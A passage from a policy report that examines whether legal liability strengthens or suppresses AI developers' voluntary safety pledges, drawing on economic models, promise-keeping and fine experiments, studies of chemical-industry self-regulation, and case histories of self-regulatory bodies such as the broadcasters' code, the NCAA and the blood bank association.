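| 4 | 6 | 20 for skipping the precaution, pledge or no pledge | −10 | −4 | −8 | Pledges and keeps |

Without liability, the firm profits from making a pledge it will break, because the pledge is worth 6 and the expected loss of reputation is only 4. A liability of 20 for broken pledges makes this unprofitable, but keeping the pledge would still cost more than it is worth, so the firm makes no pledge. If the pledge is worth 12, the same liability makes the firm keep it.

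In Case 4 the law requires every firm to take the precaution. A firm that makes no pledge now loses 10 if it takes the precaution and expects to lose 10 if it skips it. It does better to make the pledge and keep it, because the pledge is worth 6. Liability that applies only to pledges can therefore suppress them, while a duty on every firm supports them. The firm is worse off in Case 4 than in any other case, so it has a reason to oppose such a duty.

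Deception claims against AI developers resemble Cases 2 and 3, since a company that promised nothing has little to fear from them. Negligence is closer to Case 4, because every developer owes reasonable care. But the firm in Case 4 makes the pledge only if a silent firm has more than a 20% chance of being held liable by a court, and a negligence plaintiff has to prove that the missing precaution caused an injury. California's SB 53 falls in between, since a large developer can comply by promising a precaution that costs far less than 10.

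The firm's silence in Case 2 does not clearly reduce safety, because the firm took no precaution in Case 1 either. The public has lost only a false reassurance. In this simple model, liability for broken pledges never deters a firm from making a pledge it would have kept anyway, because a firm that keeps its pledge pays nothing.

That changes if lawsuits also burden firms that keep their promises. With no legal threat, a firm with 24 rather than 8 in reputation to lose and a pledge worth 12 keeps the pledge and gains 2. If defence costs or a court's mistake would lower that payoff by 3, to −1, the firm drops both the pledge and the precaution. An antitrust suit over a joint slowdown has the same effect, since it penalises companies for keeping a promise.

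A firm can also choose a vaguer promise. Suppose the vaguer promise is worth 3 and carries no liability, because a court would treat it as puffery. The firm in Case 3 would switch to it, since keeping the precise pledge earns only 2. The firm in Case 4 would not, because vague wording does not release it from the general duty, and switching would leave it with −7 instead of −4.

The chance of discovery matters as much as the size of the penalty. The firm prefers to keep its pledge only if p(r + L) is greater than c. The liability has to exceed 12 if the chance of discovery is 50%, and 42 if the chance is 20%. An auditor or a whistleblower may therefore strengthen a promise that outsiders can hardly check, such as protecting model weights, more than a larger fine would.

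The reputational loss may also be smaller than the model assumes, particularly when the victims are not the firm's customers. In *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019) confirmed an earlier finding that share prices fell after companies' violations became public but that the reputational part of the loss was, on average, statistically insignificant. If r were zero, the liability would have to exceed 20 even with a 50% chance of discovery.

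### When the threat is a new law

A pledge may be valuable partly because it helps a firm avoid a stricter law. Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, modelled a polluter that joins a voluntary agreement because legislation may follow if it refuses. The agreement can also save the firm and the government money, since the firm chooses how to cut its pollution and the government has less to administer.

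Suppose a law would cost the firm 20 and has a 50% chance of passing. The firm expects to lose 10 if it refuses to cooperate, so it will accept any agreement that costs less than 10. How much it gives up depends on bargaining power, which is central to Segerson and Miceli's analysis in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998). A regulator that can make a final offer can demand precautions costing nearly 10. If the firm makes the final offer, it can propose the least that the regulator would prefer to trying for a law. A voluntary agreement can therefore protect the environment better or worse than the regulator could expect from pursuing legislation.

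In the model in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000), the threat comes from consumers, who can campaign for a law but find campaigning costly. Suppose a law would be worth 5 to consumers and a campaign for it would cost them 3. If firms voluntarily provide protection worth slightly more than 2, the law would add less than 3, so a campaign would no longer be worthwhile. Consumers do about as well as if they had campaigned and won, but they get much less protection than the law would have given them. The paper also found support for the model in data on toxic releases, which fell when the threat of regulation grew.

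An industry that promises too little is most at risk from legislation, so the threat of it makes a pledge more valuable. A deception suit over a broken pledge is most dangerous to a company that promised a lot. A developer facing both threats would want a pledge that impresses legislators but gives a plaintiff little to use.

Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, suggested that governments may offer voluntary schemes not from a position of strength but as a weak substitute for a tax that political opposition has made impossible. The White House accord of September 2026 looks more like such a substitute than like the bargain in Segerson and Miceli's model, since the administration's own plan for federal oversight had stalled. The bills now before Congress could change that by making a binding law more likely.

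Companies also have a reason to leave the work to others. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, studied an industry that must meet a joint target for cutting emissions or face a tax. They found that some firms would still join even though others could benefit for free. Suppose the tax would cost each of ten firms 10, and meeting the target costs 65 in total. Seven firms can meet it for about 9.3 each, which is less than the tax. If one of them left, the other six would have to pay about 10.8 each, so they would give up and all ten firms would pay the tax. The seven therefore stay, and the other three contribute nothing.

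This result may not carry over well to AI. The harm from pollution depends on the total, so seven careful polluters can make up for three careless ones. But if one AI developer releases a model capable of helping terrorists, the other developers' care cannot offset the danger. An AI agreement could therefore prevent regulation without removing the danger if some leading developers refuse to join, as Meta has refused industry-wide coordination.

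Firms also sometimes act voluntarily without being threatened. One possible explanation for companies' environmental efforts, according to Lyon's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts*, is that pollution is a symptom of wasteful production, so cutting it saves money. In the model of one firm, c would then be negative, and the firm would take the precaution regardless of the law.

### Why people keep promises nobody can enforce

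In the model, a firm breaks its promise whenever that pays. Many people do not behave this way, even when nobody can catch them. Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, paired students in California to play a game once. The first player could end the game, leaving both with $5, or trust the second player. The second player could then keep $14 and leave the first with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die that gave the first player $12 five times out of six and nothing otherwise. A first player who got nothing could not tell whether the second player had kept the $14 or had rolled the die and lost.

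When the players could not communicate, 44% of second players chose to roll, compared with 67% when second players could first send a written message. In a version where the first player could walk away with $7, these messages raised the share from 25% to 49%. Messages from the first player to the second did not raise it.

Across the two versions, 79% of second players who sent a promise rolled, compared with 33% of those who could have sent one but did not. Some of that gap is probably a selection effect, since people who already meant to cooperate had more reason to promise. The higher cooperation in the groups with messages is better evidence that communication changed behaviour. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* reports a double-blind repeat of the experiment, designed to rule out that participants were protecting their reputation with the experimenter. The results were statistically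 indistinguishable from the originals.

Charness and Dufwenberg thought that people keep promises to avoid the guilt of disappointing someone who expects them to. In the $5 version with messages, second players who rolled guessed on average that first players put the chance of cooperation at 73%, while those who did not roll guessed 45%. But this gap could also arise if people dislike breaking their word and assume that others can predict what they will do.

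*Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (Vanberg, 2008) reports an experiment with 192 students in Germany that separated these explanations. Pairs exchanged messages, and most people promised to roll if they got the chance. The computer then picked one person in each pair to decide whether to roll, and gave half of these deciders a new partner. The switched deciders could read the new partner's earlier conversation and see whether someone else had promised that partner a roll. The new partners did not know about the switch and expected just as much as partners who had not been switched.

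Of the deciders who had made a promise and stayed with the same partner, 73% rolled. Of those who had made a promise but were moved to a partner holding someone else's promise, 54% rolled, about the same share as when the new partner had received no promise. The 73% and 54% groups had nearly the same beliefs about what their partners expected. People therefore seem to feel bound by their own promises and not by expectations that somebody else created. Later experiments suggest that expectations may still matter to people who made the promise themselves.

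For companies, this is a reason to worry about turnover. The executive who announces a safety pledge is often not the engineer who has to delay a release because of it, and may have left by the time the pledge becomes expensive to keep. A successor may treat the pledge as someone else's promise. A legal duty has the advantage of binding the company no matter who runs it.

The form of a promise may also matter. In a follow-up experiment, Charness and Dufwenberg (2008, *Broken Promises*) let second players send only a prewritten, bare promise or nothing, instead of writing their own message. Cooperation was much the same as when no messages were possible. Perhaps people feel less committed to a sentence that someone else drafted, in which case a company's signature on a prepared joint text would have little moral force. But several AI companies negotiated the texts they signed, so the experiment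 is only a rough comparison.

### Fines and crowding out

If people keep promises partly out of conscience, a legal penalty could weaken that motive, an effect economists call crowding out. The best-known evidence is *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), which followed ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. Parents were supposed to collect their children by four o'clock, but the contract mentioned no penalty for lateness. From the fifth week, six centres charged 10 shekels, then about $2.70, for each child whose parents came at least ten minutes late. They dropped the fine at the start of the seventeenth week. The table gives the average number of late pick-ups per centre each week.

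| | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness roughly doubled in the centres with the fine and stayed high after the fine ended. One explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, and the fine turned lateness into a service they could buy. Gneezy and Rustichini also proposed that the fine gave parents information. Before the fine, parents did not know what would happen if they were late too often, and might have feared that the centre would exclude their child. Once it was introduced, they had reason to think a small charge was the worst they would face.

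The information explanation is relevant to SB 53 and its $1 million cap on penalties. A developer that had only a vague worry about the consequences of ignoring its framework can now estimate the penalty, though not the cost of any private lawsuits that follow.

Later work suggests that the Haifa result depends heavily on the circumstances. When researchers described similar situations in online surveys, respondents predicted less lateness under fines, and the effect disappeared when the fines ended. A survey cannot reproduce the embarrassment of facing a tired teacher, but an actual fine in France also reduced lateness. In *La construction d'une sanction*, Deschamps and Pénin (2014) studied Asnières-sur-Seine, a town near Paris that began fining late parents at its 32 children's centres in January 2013. Late pick-ups fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013.

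Deschamps and Pénin point to three differences from Haifa. The town consulted parents before adopting the fine, justified it by the trouble that lateness caused staff, and made it rise with the length of the delay and the parents' income, with exclusion as a last resort. Their study cannot show which of these differences mattered. It also cannot show whether lateness would have fallen without the fine, because the fine applied throughout the town and left no unfined centres for comparison.

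*Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab* (Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup, 2019) found both effects at once. Participants were paid in advance to do a task. Anyone who failed to do it kept the money but left a partner with extra work. Depending on their group, those who failed then owed the partner nothing, a small fine or a fine proportional to the extra work. Average performance was the same in all three groups, but fines made people who cared about others perform less and selfish people perform more.

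In another version, the fine went to the experimenter instead of the partner. Participants could no longer see it as compensation for the person they had let down, and those who cared about others became more likely to do the work. If companies react similarly, they might see damages paid to a plaintiff as the price of breaking a pledge, and a penalty paid to the state as more of a punishment. That would favour enforcement by attorneys general over private suits, though injured people would then receive no compensation.

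Crowding out can also outweigh the benefit of an incentive. *Do incentive contracts crowd out voluntary cooperation?* (Fehr and Gächter, 2001) reports an experiment with employment-style contracts in which contracts with incentives produced less in total than contracts without any. The people offering the contracts still preferred the incentives, because they got a larger share of the smaller total. Support for a sanction among those who impose it is therefore poor evidence that it works.

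### Weak, medium and strong enforcement

*More Order with Less Law* (Bohnet, Frey and Huck, 2001) compared weak, medium and strong legal enforcement and found that medium did worst. This research is often summarised as showing that weak enforcement is worse than none, but the paper did not test a complete absence of enforcement.

The 154 participants, at Berkeley and Harvard, played nine rounds of a contract game. In each round, if the first player chose not to offer a contract, both players received 50 cents. If the first player offered one and the second performed it, each received $1.50. If the second player breached, the second received $2.50 and the first 20 cents, unless the contract was enforced, in which case the first received $1.50 and the second $1.20. The chance of enforcement was 10%, 50% or 90% in the first three rounds and 10% for everyone afterwards. In all but one session,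 players met a new partner each round.

The table combines their results from the first three rounds of the sessions with changing partners.

| Chance of enforcement | First player's expected payoff from a breached contract | Second player's expected payoff from breaching | Contracts offered | Offered contracts performed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.33 | $2.37 | 41 of 81 | 21 of 41 (51%) |
| 50% | $0.85 | $1.85 | 78 of 84 | 25 of 78 (32%) |
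| 90% | $1.37 | $1.33 | 42 of 42 | 36 of 42 (86%) |

At 90%, breaching no longer pays. At 50% it does, but the first player should offer a contract even to someone who is certain to breach, because offering earns an expected 85 cents and refusing earns 50. First players therefore have no reason to be careful about whom they trust, and dishonest partners prosper. At 10%, trusting a dishonest partner is a mistake, so in the theory behind the experiment, people look for signs of honesty and honest partners get more business.

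Under 10% enforcement, second players performed 41% of the contracts offered in the fourth round and 77% in the ninth. Of the 69 second players, 33 switched from breaching to performing and only 4 behaved in ways that the theory did not predict.

Bohnet and her co-authors concluded that weak enforcement can eventually be as efficient as strong enforcement, but their results seem to show that it was less efficient. About half of first players still refused to offer a contract in the last round, so only 26 of 69 possible contracts succeeded, compared with 36 of 42 under strong enforcement. Participants also learned only how the whole group had behaved, so they could not pick out honest partners as the theory requires, and the experiment therefore supports the predicted pattern better than the theory's explanation for it.

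Medium enforcement of AI pledges could make outsiders complacent. If governments and customers assume that courts will deal with any broken pledge, they may stop demanding audits, even though plaintiffs win only some of the time. A developer that breaks its promises would then face less scrutiny than it did when everyone knew the promises were unenforceable.

The results were very different in the session where eight pairs stayed together. With the same 50% enforcement, second players performed 22 of the 23 contracts offered in the first three rounds, and still performed all eight in the next-to-last round. No first player offered a contract in the last round, when there was no future business left to protect. This small session may be the more relevant one for AI developers, because they deal repeatedly with the same governments, large customers and competitors. The exception would be a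 developer that expected its next model to give it a decisive lead, since it might care much less about later dealings.

### From people to companies

Most of these experiments involved students playing for a few dollars. A company does not feel guilt, and its lawyers can calculate what a breach would cost, so the model's arithmetic probably applies better to companies than to people. The findings about conscience apply mainly through a company's employees, who may insist that it keep a pledge they believe in, as some did at OpenAI. Crowding out could occur if legal risk moved decisions from safety staff to lawyers, so that the company asked whether the pledge's wording forbids releasing an AI system instead of whether the system is dangerous.

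The experiment by Kornhauser and her colleagues suggests that this harm would be uneven. Liability should improve the behaviour of a developer that cares little about safety, since it has little sense of moral obligation to lose, but a sincere developer has more to lose if it starts to treat its pledges as legal obligations it can pay to break. Courts cannot easily apply different rules to the two, and a penalty large enough to deter the careless developer would probably matter more than any loss of goodwill at the sincere one.

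The biggest difference between these experiments and a company's situation is that a company can rewrite its promise. None of the experiments let people choose between precise and vague wording after learning that a broken promise would carry a penalty, so none tested the hypothesis that lawsuits lead developers to promise less. An inexpensive experiment could test it. Participants would write promises under three rules: no penalty, a penalty for breaking a promise, and the same penalty for anyone who failed to cooperate, whatever they had promised. If the model of one firm is right, the penalty for broken promises would produce fewer or vaguer promises, and the general penalty would not.

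## Statistics from other industries: self-regulation with and without legal pressure

There are too few AI developers for a large statistical study, but thousands of American factories have promised to control their own pollution. The law requires large factories to report their toxic emissions, so researchers can compare what companies promised with what they did. The main difficulty is a selection effect, since companies that join a voluntary scheme may already be cleaner or dirtier than the rest.

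### Promises to self-police

Since 1995, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has reduced fines under its Audit Policy for companies that find their own violations, report them promptly, correct them and commit to preventing them from recurring. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 and asked which of those that committed to policing themselves actually did so.

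Facilities followed through on their commitments more often when regulators were watching them and their competitors closely, and less often when they had made the commitments under an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with poor compliance records were also significantly less likely to follow through.

The first two results are compatible because inspections and threats, though both forms of legal pressure, matter at different times. Inspections come after the promise and raise the chance that someone will notice a breach, while a threat comes before it and affects who makes it. If a regulator tells a factory to start policing itself or face penalties, a manager with no intention of doing so may sign just to avoid them. Without the threat, most of those who sign probably wanted to.

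Short and Toffel emphasise motives, arguing that coercion can undermine a company's sense that it ought to comply, which is a form of crowding out. Their results also fit another explanation, that threats only bring in reluctant companies. In that case threats do little harm, because those companies would otherwise have promised nothing. If threats make willing companies less conscientious, however, they can leave everyone worse off. The study can't fully separate the two explanations, because regulators do not choose at random whom to inspect or threaten.

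*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that facilities that reported their own violations and committed to self-policing later improved both their legal compliance and their environmental performance. Regulators responded by spending less effort on them. A 2008 version of the paper found strong evidence of improvement among facilities with clean records but no evidence of it among those with more problematic records. Self-reporting therefore seems to be a good sign mainly in companies that were already behaving well. Regulators also take a risk when they reward a promise to self-police with fewer inspections, because close inspection was one of the factors associated with keeping that promise.

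Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, compared violations that companies disclosed under the EPA's Audit Policy with those that the agency found through its usual enforcement. The disclosed violations were typically minor, and they concerned paperwork more often and emissions less often. Companies may have been hiding serious violations, or the companies that audit themselves may have had fewer of them to report.

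### Responsible Care, a programme without sanctions

The American chemical industry's trade association created the Responsible Care programme in 1989 and required every member to adopt it. Five years earlier, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14% during the 1980s.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes how little the chemical industry's Responsible Care program required. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices, but companies set their own targets, much as the Seoul signatories set their own danger thresholds. Using less office paper could satisfy the requirement to reduce waste. Members graded themselves each year, and the industry association had not expelled anyone for failing to comply. One of its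 board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association was lenient partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish one another for breaking a joint agreement.

Several studies have compared members' plants with other American chemical plants. King and Lenox measured pollution, weighting each chemical by its toxicity, and so did Gamper-Rabindran and Finger in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013). *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied accidents. From 2005 the association required members to get outside certification. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) tested whether this reduced emissions, and *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation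 of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) tested whether it reduced accidents.

| Study | Sample | Outcome | Members compared with non-members | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| King and Lenox | 3,606 plants, 1987–1996 | Yearly improvement in emissions | Slower, but not significantly so when each firm is compared with itself | Few firms joined or left |
| Gamper-Rabindran and Finger | 3,278 plants, 1988–2001 | Emissions | 15.9% higher | Depends on assumptions about why firms joined |
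| Finger and Gamper-Rabindran | 2,963 plants, 1988–2001 | Accidents | 2.99 or 0.66 fewer per 100 plants a year, depending on the method | The two estimates are far apart |
| Vidovic and colleagues | 821 plants, 1996–2010 | Emissions after certification | No discernible effect | Could miss a modest effect |
| Li and colleagues | 1,136 plants, 1996–2010 | Accidents after certification | No significant effect | Accidents are rare, so a real effect is hard to detect |

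### Whether members polluted less

King and Lenox found that the companies that joined Responsible Care were larger, better known and more focused on chemicals than non-members, and that they polluted more than other companies of similar size in the same line of business. A simple comparison of members' and non-members' pollution levels would therefore have made the programme look harmful even if it had no effect.

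King and Lenox instead compared how fast companies improved, adjusting for size, sector and past pollution. Members improved slightly more slowly than non-members, by about a tenth of a standard deviation a year. King and Lenox then compared each company with itself over time, which removes constant differences between companies. The gap was no longer statistically significant, but this test relied on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. Membership grew only from 130 firms to 160, out of about 1,500 in the industry.

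King and Lenox also made a comparison that includes the years before the programme began. After 1990, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by about 2. This difference remained significant when they compared each company with itself over time. They suggest the programme may have directed public pressure towards the companies outside it. Members might also have had fewer cheap improvements left to make.

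Gamper-Rabindran and Finger handled selection differently. They looked for circumstances that would push a company to join Responsible Care without directly changing pollution at the plant they were studying. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining becomes cheaper for the company, and if Dow joins, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too. The pressure in New Jersey should not otherwise affect pollution in Louisiana, so they can attribute any change there to membership.

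The method fails if what happens at one plant affects another. If Dow used its New Jersey technology in Louisiana, membership would look better than it was, so this cannot explain the higher pollution that Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found. A more serious problem is that companies under pressure in one place may have moved their dirtiest production to another, which would raise pollution at members' other plants even if Responsible Care had no effect.

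The estimated 15.9% increase is large, equal to about four years of the industry's average progress. But the earlier draft, which used a smaller sample, found no average effect on pollution per employee in most versions of the analysis and increases of 7–9% in a few. There is therefore fairly strong evidence that Responsible Care failed to reduce pollution, but weaker evidence that it increased pollution.

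### Why accidents were different

Members did better on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated that joining cut accidents by 69% when they used regulatory pressure over pollution to account for selection. When they matched members with similar non-members, the reduction was less than a quarter as large. Matching can adjust only for differences researchers can measure. The first method works only if pressure over pollution doesn't affect accidents directly, which is doubtful because a plant that stores fewer toxic chemicals has less to spill. Even the smaller reduction would save $180 million a year.

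The contrast with pollution makes sense if companies put more effort into preventing harm that they have to pay for. An explosion can destroy a plant and stop production, whereas legal emissions mostly harm neighbours. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* covers work-related accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital. Private lawsuits probably explain little of the difference, because American workers generally cannot sue their employer over an injury and must claim from workers' compensation insurance instead.

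### What outside certification changed

After disappointing early results, the association announced outside certification in 2002 and gave members until the end of 2007 to complete their first audits. Members' emissions and accidents did not fall detectably compared with those of non-members. Both studies compared changes at members' plants with changes at other plants over the same period, so nationwide trends should not have biased the results, and both tested for selection effects.

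The design of the audits may explain this. Auditors certified that a company had a system for managing its environmental and safety performance, but did not require it to reach a particular level of emissions. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) gives another possible reason. By 2002, laws and regulations covered 75% of the programme's original activities, up from 13% in 1988, so auditors were often checking that members did things non-members also had to do.

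Responsible Care may still have protected the industry. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that the harm one company's accident did to other chemical companies increased after a major industry crisis and decreased after the industry set up Responsible Care. King and Lenox also suggest that companies had a legal reason to join, since one accused of negligence could cite its membership as evidence that it followed accepted practice. Companies in dirtier sectors joined more often, which fits this explanation, but they may have wanted better publicity instead. If King and Lenox are right, the threat of lawsuits can lead companies to join a voluntary scheme without making them safer. A court could prevent this by judging a company on its conduct rather than its membership.

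### Private lawsuits

All of the legal pressure in Short and Toffel's study came from regulators. The effect of private lawsuits is harder to isolate, because a company that injures people usually faces lawsuits and inspections at the same time. Some of the best evidence comes from medicine, where laws sometimes give similar patients different rights to sue.

Frakes and Gruber's *Defensive Medicine* (2019) used one such difference in the American military. Service members treated in military hospitals could not sue for negligent care, but their families could sue over treatment in the same hospitals, and everyone could sue over treatment in civilian ones. Some military hospitals also closed, which moved patients to civilian care for reasons unrelated to their health. The paper found suggestive evidence that immunity from suits reduced spending on hospital stays by 5%, with no measurable harm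 to patients. The threat of lawsuits thus seems to have made doctors provide more care without making patients safer. However, the government pays claims against military doctors, so they may fear a suit less than a private company would.

Other studies of malpractice mostly agree. Mello, Frakes and colleagues reviewed 37 of them in *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (2020). Of the 20 that looked at deaths outside obstetrics, 15 found no link between deaths and the risk of being sued. But Zabinski and Black, in *The deterrent effect of tort law* (2022), found that patient safety generally declined after five states capped damages, which suggests that malpractice suits can deter carelessness.

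While those studies of doctors help show whether lawsuits improve conduct, Bourveau, Lou and Wang's *Shareholder Litigation and Corporate Disclosure* (2018) examines whether lawsuits make companies disclose less. It looks at state laws that made it harder for shareholders to sue directors on a company's behalf. States adopted these laws at different times, so the researchers could compare companies that were already covered with companies that were not. Covered companies published more earnings forecasts and longer discussions of their business, mainly because of changes at companies that had faced a higher risk of such suits.

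This is the closest large-sample support for the hypothesis that legal risk makes companies promise less, but it is indirect because it concerns earnings forecasts rather than safety pledges. Companies may also have disclosed more because investors who had lost a way to discipline managers wanted more information. Securities fraud suits can instead encourage disclosure, since investors can sue a company for hiding bad news.

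No large study seems to have tested whether private lawsuits make companies keep voluntary safety promises. The evidence on litigation is thinner than the evidence on inspections, and it comes from settings where the law already imposed a duty of care or honesty and the defendant had made no safety pledge.

### What carries over to AI developers

A similar study of AI developers could compare only about a dozen companies. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's larger estimate implies that, without Responsible Care, about 4.3 accidents would have occurred per 100 plants each year. If 12 AI developers had serious accidents at that rate, they would have about one every two years in total. A programme that prevented 69% of them would reduce this to about one every six years, and researchers would need decades of data to distinguish that reduction from chance.

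The harms that safety frameworks are meant to prevent may also be much rarer and larger than these accidents. A drop in ordinary accidents at chemical plants does not show that another Bhopal has become less likely. Damages are also a poor deterrent when a disaster would cost more than the company could pay.

Researchers also have much less data on AI. Federal law makes chemical plants report their emissions every year, by plant and by chemical, but King and Lenox still had to estimate how much each plant produced. No inspection agency collects comparable data on AI developers. California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office. The office is due to publish annual summaries from 2027, but these will be anonymised, so the public will learn something about how often incidents happen but almost nothing about which companies keep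 their promises.

The certification results probably carry over better to AI, because they depend less on the number of companies than on what auditors check. If the auditors that AI developers hire under the White House accord only confirm that a company has a testing procedure, they will do much the same job as Responsible Care's auditors. They would learn more by repeating some of the tests, or by checking whether a model that crossed a threshold received the safeguards the company promised.

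King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need explicit sanctions from "informed outsiders". A court can impose sanctions, but it becomes informed only after someone sues and the case reaches discovery. That makes it a slow substitute for an inspector, particularly in an industry that releases new models every few months.

Short and Toffel's results suggest that pledges made under an explicit legal threat need the most monitoring. OpenAI gave its 2025 undertakings to Delaware and California under something close to such a threat. If AI developers behave like the factories they studied, OpenAI is less likely to keep those undertakings than promises it volunteered, unless the two states' attorneys general keep checking.

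## Case histories: what happened to self-regulatory bodies when disputes moved to court

A self-regulatory body writes standards for an industry, judges complaints about companies, or does both. Most such bodies have no legal power of their own and depend on companies' cooperation. Lawsuits have weakened them in four ways: courts have struck down their rules, juries have made them pay damages for bad standards, people have sued instead of bringing complaints to them, and settlements have replaced their programmes. Many of these bodies were already in trouble when the suits began, so it is often hard to tell how much damage the litigation did.

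### Courts strike down the rules

From 1952, the National Association of Broadcasters (NAB), an American trade association, ran a Television Code that covered violence, children's programmes and advertising. In 1978 more than 65% of commercial stations subscribed, and they accounted for about 85% of viewing, according to *United States v. National Association of Broadcasters* (1982), a ruling by the federal district court in Washington. Subscribers could display a seal of good practice. After a hearing, the NAB could suspend a station that broke the code and take away its seal.

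The Justice Department sued in 1979, arguing that the advertising rules made airtime scarce and expensive. The code limited network stations to nine and a half minutes of commercials an hour in prime time, restricted how often commercials could interrupt a programme, and barred companies from advertising two products in a commercial shorter than 60 seconds.

In March 1982 Judge Harold Greene struck down only the code's rule about two products, as illegal per se. The rule forced some advertisers to buy twice the airtime they wanted, which could cost them well over $100,000 extra on a popular programme. He thought the other limits needed a trial because advertising might have been scarce even without the code, since an hour has only 60 minutes and broadcasters had a legal duty to serve the public interest.

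The association avoided that trial by agreeing in July to a settlement that banned all the disputed rules and any similar ones in future. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (1982) explains that individual broadcasters could still set their own limits, and that the settlement did not affect the rest of the code. But the association soon abandoned the whole code, including its standards on violence, as MacCarthy (1995) recounts in *Broadcast Self-Regulation*.

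The suit seems to have done more to end this code than the code's earlier failures did. The code had never restricted cigarette advertising, which brought in a tenth of broadcasters' advertising revenue, and Congress eventually banned cigarette ads. Yet the code was still useful. In 1974 the Federal Communications Commission decided not to limit advertising during children's programmes because the code already did.

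The suit was one of several causes. MacCarthy also points to a less interventionist regulator and to broadcasters' growing belief that a code would threaten their freedom of speech. Broadcasters had also lost a case in 1976, when a judge ruled that the commission had illegally pressed the networks to keep early evening programmes suitable for families. He also criticised joint enforcement by broadcasters in general. An appeals court overturned the ruling in 1979, but by then the ruling had made enforceable codes look legally dangerous.

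That caution lasted for years. When Senator Paul Simon asked the networks why they had no joint standards on television violence, they cited antitrust law. Congress gave them a three-year exemption in 1990, and in 1993 the Justice Department suggested that the exemption might not be necessary. The association issued new principles on violence in 1990 that closely resembled the old code, but it left each station to interpret and apply them.

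The National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA), which governs most American college sport, lost its authority more gradually. It had long barred colleges from paying athletes much beyond the cost of their education. In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the NCAA's limits on education-related benefits, such as paid internships, broke antitrust law. Nine days later, the NCAA suspended its ban on athletes selling the use of their names and images. The ruling did not require this, but several state laws allowing such deals were about to take effect.

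More suits followed, and in June 2025 a judge approved the settlement of *House v. NCAA*. WilmerHale's *Final Approval for House v. NCAA Settlement Brings New Era, More Litigation* (2025) reports that former and current athletes will receive $2.8 billion over ten years. Each college can also pay its athletes directly, up to about $20.5 million a year at first. The largest conferences set up a new body, the College Sports Commission, to enforce the limits.

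The new body soon had similar problems. It asked 68 universities to sign an agreement to obey it, but too few had signed by its December 2025 deadline, according to Mondaq's *Another Open Question In NIL Enforcement* (2026). Several state attorneys general had objected to the penalties, which could cost a university all its conference revenue if someone else sued over the commission's rules. By January 2026 the commission had rejected more than 500 deals without any clear power to make universities comply. Mondaq's *College Sports' Search For Order Continues* (2026) describes a suit two athletes filed that June accusing the NCAA, the conferences and the commission of fixing prices.

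The NCAA has asked Congress for help, and in September 2026 the Senate passed a bill, 77 to 22, that would give it a limited, conditional antitrust exemption, as NPR reported in *The Senate passes the Protect College Sports Act* (2026). Senate Legislative Counsel's *Protect College Sports Act of 2026* (2026), a draft from eleven days before the vote, also provides for an athletes' ombudsman, protection for whistleblowers and athlete representatives on governing boards. House leaders planned a vote for the first week of December but conceded that the bill faced "real challenges", according to Legal 500's *Protect College Sports Act* (2026).

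Lawsuits clearly broke the NCAA's control over athletes' pay, but by then its rules had become hard to defend because colleges were earning very large sums from athletes they did not pay. The NCAA kept defending its rules and lost them one at a time, unlike the broadcasters, who gave up a code that courts had left mostly intact.

### The body pays for its own standards

William Snyder contracted HIV from a blood transfusion during heart surgery in New Jersey in August 1984. The blood came from a member of the American Association of Blood Banks, which set standards for, inspected and accredited nearly every blood bank in the country, according to LexPlug's case summary, *William v. American Ass'n of Blood Banks*. No direct test for the virus existed yet. Blood banks could have screened donors with a hepatitis B test, because many people at risk of AIDS had also had hepatitis, but the association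 had not recommended it.

In *Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks* (1996), New Jersey's supreme court upheld a jury verdict that found the association 30% responsible. The court held that the association owed a duty of care to people who received its members' blood. The association had sought a dominant role in blood safety and encouraged others to rely on its standards. A dissenting judge agreed that a duty existed but would have required only good faith, because the association was doing something close to a government's job.

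A California appeals court reached the opposite result in *N.N.V. v. American Ass'n of Blood Banks* (1999). A child had contracted HIV from a transfusion in December 1984, four months after Snyder's. The court found that the association owed the child no duty over its earlier recommendations, partly because scientists still disagreed about what to do. Reed Smith (2000), a law firm, asked whether anyone should be able to sue an association for negligence when its members were free to ignore the standard.

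The blood bank association survived *Snyder* and still accredits blood banks. The verdict could compensate Snyder, but it came long after the association's failure and too late to make transfusions safer from HIV, because a direct test for the virus had been available since 1985.

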